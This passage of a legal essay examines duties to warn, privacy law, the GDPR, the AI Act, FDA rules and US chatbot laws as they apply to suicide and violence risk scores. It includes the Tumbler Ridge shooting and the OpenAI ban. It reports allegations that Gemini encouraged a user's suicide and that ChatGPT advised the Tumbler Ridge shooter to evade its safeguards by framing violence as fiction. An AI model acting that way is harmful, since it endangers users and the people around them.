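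Canada's common law similarly distinguishes professionals from bystanders. *Machine MD* (Mercer, Nunnelley and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop about software that looks for suicide risk in public Twitter posts. Jennifer Chandler of the University of Ottawa said that if such a tool became part of standard care, a clinician who ignored its warning about a patient could be liable. A clinician who overreacted to a false positive could face claims of battery or false imprisonment. Friends who received an alert would generally have no duty to help, though participants thought Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms might impose one there.

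### What privacy law permits

In the United States, a federal health privacy rule, 45 CFR 164.512(j), lets doctors, hospitals and health insurers disclose a patient's information without permission in some emergencies. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, they must believe in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent threat" to someone's health or safety. The recipient must be reasonably able to help, and HHS, the federal health department, says this can include the police, relatives or the target of the threat. HHS also says in *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* that it would not second-guess a health professional's good-faith judgement.

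The rule permits disclosure but does not require it, and a disclosure must also comply with other laws and professional ethics. Any duty to disclose must come from another source, usually state law.

| | Patient may harm someone else | Patient may attempt suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Federal privacy rule | Clinician may tell someone who can reduce a serious and imminent threat | The same |
| California duty of care | Therapist must take reasonable steps to protect the victim | Psychiatrist must take reasonable preventive steps, but need not tell the family |

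Today's federal rule would have allowed Greenson to phone the Bellahs if he believed their daughter was in imminent danger, but *Bellah* would not have required him to.

A risk score alone doesn't satisfy the federal rule. A prediction of risk over the next 90 days does not show that a threat is imminent, and the department defers to a professional's belief about the patient, which software cannot supply. A clinician therefore has to consider the patient before disclosing anything.

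### Whether a 3% score counts as knowledge

Applying *Tarasoff* to a score begins with its requirement of a special relationship. A treating doctor or hospital has one with the patient, but an insurer that scores members it has never treated has a weaker connection to them.

Knowledge of the danger is harder to establish. Even if a 3% score is calibrated, the patient will probably not attempt suicide. Moore had heard a patient say that he intended to kill, and Greenson had formed his own view of a patient he was treating. Neither court gave a percentage, but a 3% score is much weaker evidence than either therapist had.

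Knowing a patient's risk score can be enough to require a modest response. A doctor who knows that a patient has a 3% chance of attempting suicide within three months has a good reason to ask about suicide. Whether ignoring the score would be negligent depends on what competent clinicians do, which varies between health systems. Clinicians who treat American veterans are expected to phone flagged patients, whereas England's guidance tells staff not to use such scores to predict suicide.

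The printed number may also be wrong. Vanderbilt's silent test suggests that a court would overstate the danger about sevenfold if it treated the scores in Vanderbilt's neurology trial as what the doctors knew.

*Tarasoff*'s duty to warn requires an identifiable victim other than the patient, so a suicide score doesn't create the duty, even though the person at risk is known. A violence score may indicate that a patient is dangerous without identifying anyone a doctor could warn. The court refused to set a fixed rule for such cases, saying that a therapist need not always investigate but that "a moment's reflection" may reveal the victim.

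A reasonable response to a suicide score is ordinary good care. Asking the patient about suicidal thoughts is reasonable after almost any raised score, but disclosing the score to someone else requires much stronger evidence.

### Unread scores and models that hospitals turn off

Neither California ruling concerned a prediction that nobody had seen. The closest guide is an older standard quoted in *Tarasoff*, which requires a hospital to take reasonable care once it has "notice or knowledge of facts" suggesting that a patient is likely to harm himself. A family could argue that a score in the hospital's computer counts as notice, and the hospital could reply that no one trained to interpret the score had done so.

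Whether an unread score creates a duty to warn should depend on why nobody read it. Vanderbilt's team deliberately kept the scores from doctors during its silent test. Holding hospitals liable for every score in such a test would discourage them from testing models before using them. Once a hospital has chosen a threshold and assigned staff to follow up on flags, an unread flag is more like an abnormal blood result that nobody opened.

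Even then, the family would have to show that reading the flag would probably have prevented the death. This would be difficult, because the evaluations of the veterans' programme found no measurable fall in suicides among flagged patients. A family would have a stronger case if the flag would have led staff to notice a specific mistake, such as failing to rebook a cancelled appointment.

A hospital's duty to its patients existed before the model did and continues after the model is turned off. Turning it off is not necessarily a breach of that duty. A hospital might stop because the scores were inaccurate or because staff could not keep up with the flags, and England's guidance would support that decision. The hospital is in a worse position if it has evidence that the model helps and turns it off to avoid being accused of ignoring a warning. Staff would still have to follow up patients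 who had already been flagged. In *Tarasoff*, Powelson had ordered the destruction of Moore's notes, but the court still let the claim against Powelson proceed.

### From 100 broken confidences to two

Suppose a hospital told a relative or the police about every flagged patient without asking the patient. How many confidences it would break for each person who was really going to attempt suicide depends on the positive predictive value:

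| | 1% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences broken for each true case | 100 | 2 |
| Of these, false positives | 99 | 1 |
| Confidences broken for each attempt prevented, if telling someone works half the time | 200 | 4 |
| Read the record, ask the patient, offer an appointment | Justified | Justified, and urgent |
| Tell a relative without consent | Not justified | Only if a clinician has assessed the patient and thinks the danger is imminent |
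| Send the police or detain the patient | Not justified | Not on the score alone |

The risk among flagged patients varies widely between real programmes. At the veterans' hospitals, about one flagged patient in 19 had a recorded suicide attempt or died by suicide within 30 days, compared with about one in 225 in Vanderbilt's silent test.

The *Tarasoff* majority said that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, since patients carry out few of them, and should disclose only when necessary to avert danger. When the risk is 1%, a doctor can hardly call disclosure necessary before asking the patient. A supporter of disclosure could reply that the majority also accepted unnecessary warnings in order to save lives, which, taken literally, might justify 100 warnings to save one person. But the majority was writing about a therapist who believed that his patient would kill someone.

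Even a 50% risk may be less urgent than it sounds. If half of a group will attempt suicide within a year and the risk is spread evenly over that time, only a little over 1% will do so in the coming week. A doctor considering a call to the police needs to know about the risk tonight, which an annual score can't show but a patient's own account of a plan can.

Clark's worry about treatment applies to the false positives too. Ninety-nine patients would learn that their hospital had warned others of a danger that did not exist, and some would say less to their doctors after that. He cited a survey in which five out of seven people said they would be less open with a psychiatrist who did not promise confidentiality.

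### Companies that have no patients

A chatbot company has no patients, so a court would first have to decide whether its relationship with a user is close enough to create a duty. *Tarasoff* gives companies some support, because the court held that the campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff, even though they knew about Poddar's threat and had detained him. It found that the police had no special relationship with either of them. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the same court refused to extend a therapist's duty to church pastors who had counselled a young man before his suicide.

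Chatbot companies differ from both the police and the pastors. People have long, private conversations with their products, and Sophie Rottenberg used ChatGPT as a therapist. A company that markets a chatbot for emotional support would find it harder to deny the relationship with its users than a company that sells a coding tool.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, favours a narrow duty for AI companies. She argues that users' conversations have weaker legal protection than therapy, so a company that warned someone would break fewer promises of confidentiality. She would limit the duty to conversations that software has already flagged, and thinks it might cover self-harm as well as violence. Her argument about confidentiality is only partly convincing, because users with weak legal protection may still expect privacy, and many tell a chatbot things because they think nobody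 will read them.

Lior herself raises the main difficulties. Company reviewers may not be trained to predict violence, there could be an enormous number of false positives, and it may be unclear whom to warn. A broad duty could also lead companies to stop monitoring so that they never learn of a danger, although she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense.

In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to take his own life. According to Lior's description of the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted it. Much may depend on whether any employee saw those flags and what the company had told its staff to do about them.

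### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The best-known dispute over a company's failure to warn concerns violence against others, not suicide. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at her former school before taking her own life.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 after its systems picked up signs of possible violent intentions, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Staff considered telling the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. According to Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the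 activity and that some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting. It then discovered that Van Rootselaar had evaded the ban with a second account, paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports.

The case resembles *Tarasoff* more closely than most disputes about scores do. According to the province, people who read the conversations recommended telling the police, but senior managers overruled them, much as Powelson overruled Moore. The cases differ in important ways, since nobody has reported that Van Rootselaar named a victim, and OpenAI was not treating her. Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many other users OpenAI had banned for similar conversations, and how many of them went on to hurt anyone.

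Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. On 21 September the province sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. It wants damages and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

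The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get round its safeguards by presenting violence as fiction. The article does not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). If Mother Jones is right, the province could argue that OpenAI's own product contributed to the danger, and that part of its claim would not need to rely on a duty to warn.

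OpenAI changed its practice within weeks of the shooting. Its vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, said the company would now report the account it had banned in June 2025, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. OpenAI's later policy statement still refers to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, so the main change seems to be how readily reviewers conclude that such a risk exists.

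The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*). The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and set up crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, said its effect would depend on the details. In late September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

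The bill's protocols could treat suicide and violence differently. Police have reason to stop someone planning to attack a school whether or not it helps that person. The main justification for breaking a suicidal user's confidence is that it will help the user, and a police visit may not. A protocol could instead connect the user to a trained counsellor, and involve the police only when someone is in immediate danger and nobody else can reach them.

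## What data and medical-device law requires of a score

A duty to warn applies once a clinician or company knows of a danger. Data and medical-device laws determine whether it may produce a risk score at all, and what it owes the person scored. In the European Union, a platform's flag on a user's post, like Facebook's, is harder to justify than a hospital's suicide risk score, like the one behind Vanderbilt's alerts. In the United States, the hospital has more rules to follow than the platform.

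### A guess can be health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. Hospital records are plainly health data, but a platform might argue that a user's bleak post isn't, and that a program's guess about the post isn't either.

An August 2022 ruling by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), made that argument hard to sustain. Lithuania published anti-corruption declarations online in which heads of publicly funded bodies named their partners, so readers could work out their sexual orientation. The CJEU held that data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact get the same protection as the fact itself.

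The ruling was about sexual orientation, but the judges also held that data need no closer link to a person's health than to their political opinions to be protected, even though the GDPR refers to data "concerning" health and data "revealing" political opinions. They reasoned that the GDPR's own definition of health data covers data that reveal a person's mental health, including their future health. In a 2023 case about Meta, the same court added that the ban on processing such data applies whether or not the information is correct, so it also covers false positives.

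A suicide flag clearly counts as health data, because the software exists to infer suicide risk. It is still fair to object to reading the term so broadly in general, since almost anything people do online might reveal something about their health.

A hospital can rely on an exception for medical care by staff bound to secrecy, which doesn't require consent. Platforms have a harder time:

- Few users have given explicit consent to this use of their posts.
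- The exception for "vital interests" covers people who are unable to consent, as Jon Baines pointed out about Samaritans Radar.
- The exception for data that people have clearly made public may cover a public post, but probably not the label a company adds to it.
- A national law can allow the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations that cannot reasonably get consent process health data to protect people at risk. This may be partly why Facebook could bring its full system to the UK but not to the EU.

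### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Hospitals and platforms can reply that a human makes the decision, but the CJEU's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, limits that defence.

A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. In this case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

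The judges worried that if only the lender was treated as making a decision, the agency would not have to explain anything, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

Applying this to psychiatric scores depends on how closely people follow the score and how much the result affects the person:

| Programme | How closely people followed the flag | What followed | Likely an automated decision? |
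|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt's pop-up | Doctors chose to assess 42% of patients | Questions about suicide | No |
| The Maudsley psychosis calculator | Clinicians referred 39 of 71 eligible patients | An offer of assessment | No |
| Facebook's flag | Meta has not published the share that reviewers confirm | Sometimes police at the door | Depends on the review |

The American programmes are there for comparison, since the GDPR doesn't govern Vanderbilt's treatment of patients in Nashville.

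A high confirmation rate at Facebook would not be enough to prove that the software makes the decisions, because reviewers who judged for themselves would also often agree with accurate software. Whether reviewers have the time and information to disagree matters more. The SCHUFA ruling is also an imperfect fit for hospitals, because it concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, whereas a hospital usually calculates and uses its own.

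If a score counts as a decision, the GDPR bans it unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A decision based on health data needs either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The medical-care exception that allowed the hospital to calculate the score is not enough.

The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions would matter to a hospital that sent automatic messages to every flagged patient with no clinician involved. The hospital could argue that a message's effect is too minor to count as significant. Gregory Simon's trial makes this harder to argue, because even the offer of an online course seemed to do harm. Under the GDPR's preamble, such decisions should not concern a child.

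### What an explanation must contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her too low. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and showed her a score that suggested she was creditworthy. It claimed that any further information was a trade secret.

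An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form they can understand. Disclosing a complex formula or describing every step doesn't meet that standard, but telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result might.

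A hospital could give that kind of explanation even for a random forest. It could rerun the model without the patient's three recent emergency visits and tell her whether her score would still have been above the threshold. The explanation would describe only the model, but she could dispute the score by pointing out, for example, that one of the visits was for a broken wrist.

A company that claims information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, adds that a country may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. In Kansas, Gaggle ended a request for access by citing its intellectual property, but it could not have done so in Europe just by citing it.

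The right to an explanation applies to automated decisions, so a patient may not have it if her doctor really weighed the score. She can still ask for the score, because the right to see one's own data includes data that an organisation has generated. National laws may limit this right to protect the patient. The hospital must normally also tell patients that it produces such data, though a general privacy notice will often be enough.

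### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

The Act's ban on emotion recognition covers only inference from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. The European Commission's guidelines therefore exclude software that analyses the words. A school may not use a camera to look for unhappy pupils, but this ban would not stop it from scanning their essays for despair, as Gaggle does. The drafters made this distinction because they doubted that anyone can reliably read emotions from faces across cultures, but an essay can reveal far more than a facial expression.

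The guidelines also interpret the medical exception narrowly. It covers treatment with an approved medical device, and an employer or school could not use it to justify face-reading software that looks for depression.

The Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because its use appears on a list in the Act. A hospital's suicide-risk score would probably fall in the first group, because EU device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The list includes emergency patient triage and insurers' pricing of life and health cover, but not scanning a platform for suicidal posts.

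None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act is too demanding and that the EU has only bought itself time. Patients' advocates could instead object that the delay postpones protections for patients.

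The Act will also require organisations to tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them, and will give those people a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them. Neither provision will cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, even after 2028, so patients scored by such software will have to rely on the GDPR.

### Where American health privacy law stops

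The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and contractors that handle records for them. It lets them use records without asking patients for treatment and for their own operations, and these uses normally include risk scoring. Patients can ask a hospital not to use their records this way, but the hospital can refuse.

Under HIPAA, patients can generally see the records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them, which probably include any score a clinician has acted on. They can also ask for a correction, but HIPAA doesn't entitle them to an explanation of the score. A patient who doesn't know a score exists is unlikely to ask for it.

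HIPAA doesn't cover what people tell Facebook or ChatGPT. It protects the note a doctor makes when a patient says she thinks about dying, but if she writes the same sentence to a chatbot, it protects neither her message nor any risk flag the company attaches to it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives users about privacy, but that mostly holds companies to their own promises.

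Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in effect for most companies since March 2024, covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by algorithm. It requires consent unless the company needs the data to provide something the person asked for. It is the closest American equivalent to the CJEU's ruling on inferred data.

### When the FDA treats a score as a device

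The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and many need its review before sale. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in non-binding guidance:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It analyses medical information about a patient, or sources such as clinical guidelines.
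3. It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace or direct that judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

A suicide score based on diagnoses and visits meets the first two. Adding credit and court records, as proposed in Kaiser Permanente's survey, might make it fail the second, because the FDA expects well-accepted evidence that the information is relevant to care.

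The FDA now applies the third condition less strictly. Its 2022 guidance said that software giving a risk score for a specific medical condition failed it. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that the 2026 version drops that statement. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

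Whether the FDA regulates a predictive program depends partly on the time window. The FDA will not regulate a program that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it will if the program predicts such an event in the next 24 hours. None of the examples in the FDA's guidance concerns suicide. By analogy, the FDA would probably regulate a model of tonight's suicide risk but not the 90-day model from Simon's network. Vanderbilt's 30-day model is harder to classify, especially because the guidance treats an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device.

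The FDA's rules are strictest for forecasts used in urgent decisions, which are the ones a doctor on duty most wants. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry has little time to check the software and is more likely to defer to it.

The fourth condition makes the dispute over explanations a practical matter for developers. The FDA recommends that software include a plain-language description of its data and test results and flag missing patient information. In one of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because doctors can't see which variables influenced the suggestion. An alert that said only "elevated suicide risk score" would probably fail the condition for the same reason.

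These reasons are for the clinician, not the patient. Software that gives its recommendations directly to patients or their carers doesn't qualify for the exemption, so a developer can qualify more easily if only the doctor sees the score.

A platform can't use the exemption either, because its flags go to moderators. But the device rules apply only to products intended for a medical purpose, and a company could say it is looking for people in danger, not diagnosing an illness. Marks and Toomey have a similar dispute over whether Facebook's checks are medicine or emergency work.

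### Federal rules on hospital algorithms

Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offers, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known limits. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a new federal rule removes both requirements.

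The ONC, which certifies the software, published the rule as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) on 28 October. It takes effect on 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January. The ONC wants to cut costs for developers and hospitals, but this argument is weaker for risk scores than for outdated software features, because a hospital buying a score has few other ways to learn how well it works. The FDA still recommends that developers disclose much of the same information, but does not require it.

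The change may also make a separate rule harder to follow. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by hospitals and insurers that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a 2024 regulation has required them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The regulation doesn't forbid these variables, so Vanderbilt's model could keep the three it uses. A hospital that builds its own model knows what is in it, while one that buys a model has been able to check the 31 facts, which include whether race is an input.

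### Chatbots that must look for suicidal thoughts

New York and California require some companies to detect suicidal thoughts. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must then refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

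California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services, and the company must publish its details. Users harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. The public will then know how many flags led to referrals, but not how many of those flags were correct.

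Both laws cover chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship with the user. Companies can argue over whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT qualifies, but neither law covers an ordinary Facebook post. Neither requires a company to tell parents or the police.

### What the person can demand

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the person be told? | Can they refuse? | Can they get reasons? | Can they contest it? |
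|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if a human really decides | In force | Yes, usually in a general notice | They can often object, but the hospital may override them | Not as a specific right, but they can see the score | They can have wrong data corrected |
| GDPR, if the score decides | In force | Yes | Yes, unless a law authorises the decision | Yes | Yes, to a human |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 | Yes | No | Yes, for serious decisions | They can complain to a regulator |
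| HIPAA | In force, but not for platforms | Only in a general notice | They can ask | No, but they can usually see the score | They can ask for a correction |
| FDA device rules | In force | No | No | No, the reasons are for clinicians | No |
| The 31 facts | Due to end within weeks | No | No | No, the facts are for software users | No |
| Section 1557 | Duty on tools began in May 2025 | No | No | No | They can complain of discrimination |
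| New York and California chatbot laws | In effect since November 2025 and January 2026 | Yes, in effect, through the referral | No | No | Californians can sue over a breach |

A person comes close to having all four rights only in the second row, which covers decisions in which no human has a real say. Hospitals and platforms add human reviewers as a safeguard, but in Europe a person loses the specific right to reasons when the review is real. A hospital could still give reasons voluntarily.

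### Required in one place and restricted in another

New York requires a chatbot company to look for suicidal thoughts. Washington requires the same company to get consent before inferring them, unless it can show that the check is part of the service the user asked for. The company could reasonably argue this for a chatbot that people use for emotional support, but the argument is weaker for one that helps with tax returns.

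EU law contains a similar conflict. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious harm to users' mental well-being, while the GDPR restricts the inferences that would show them who is in distress. Because of this restriction, Facebook compromised in 2020 by hiding posts about suicide without sending them to a reviewer.

The conflict is smallest when the software responds to the user directly, keeps no record that labels them and tells nobody else. The New York and California laws require little more than that. A company that alerts a parent or calls the police does so by choice, and in the EU it needs a legal basis for each step.
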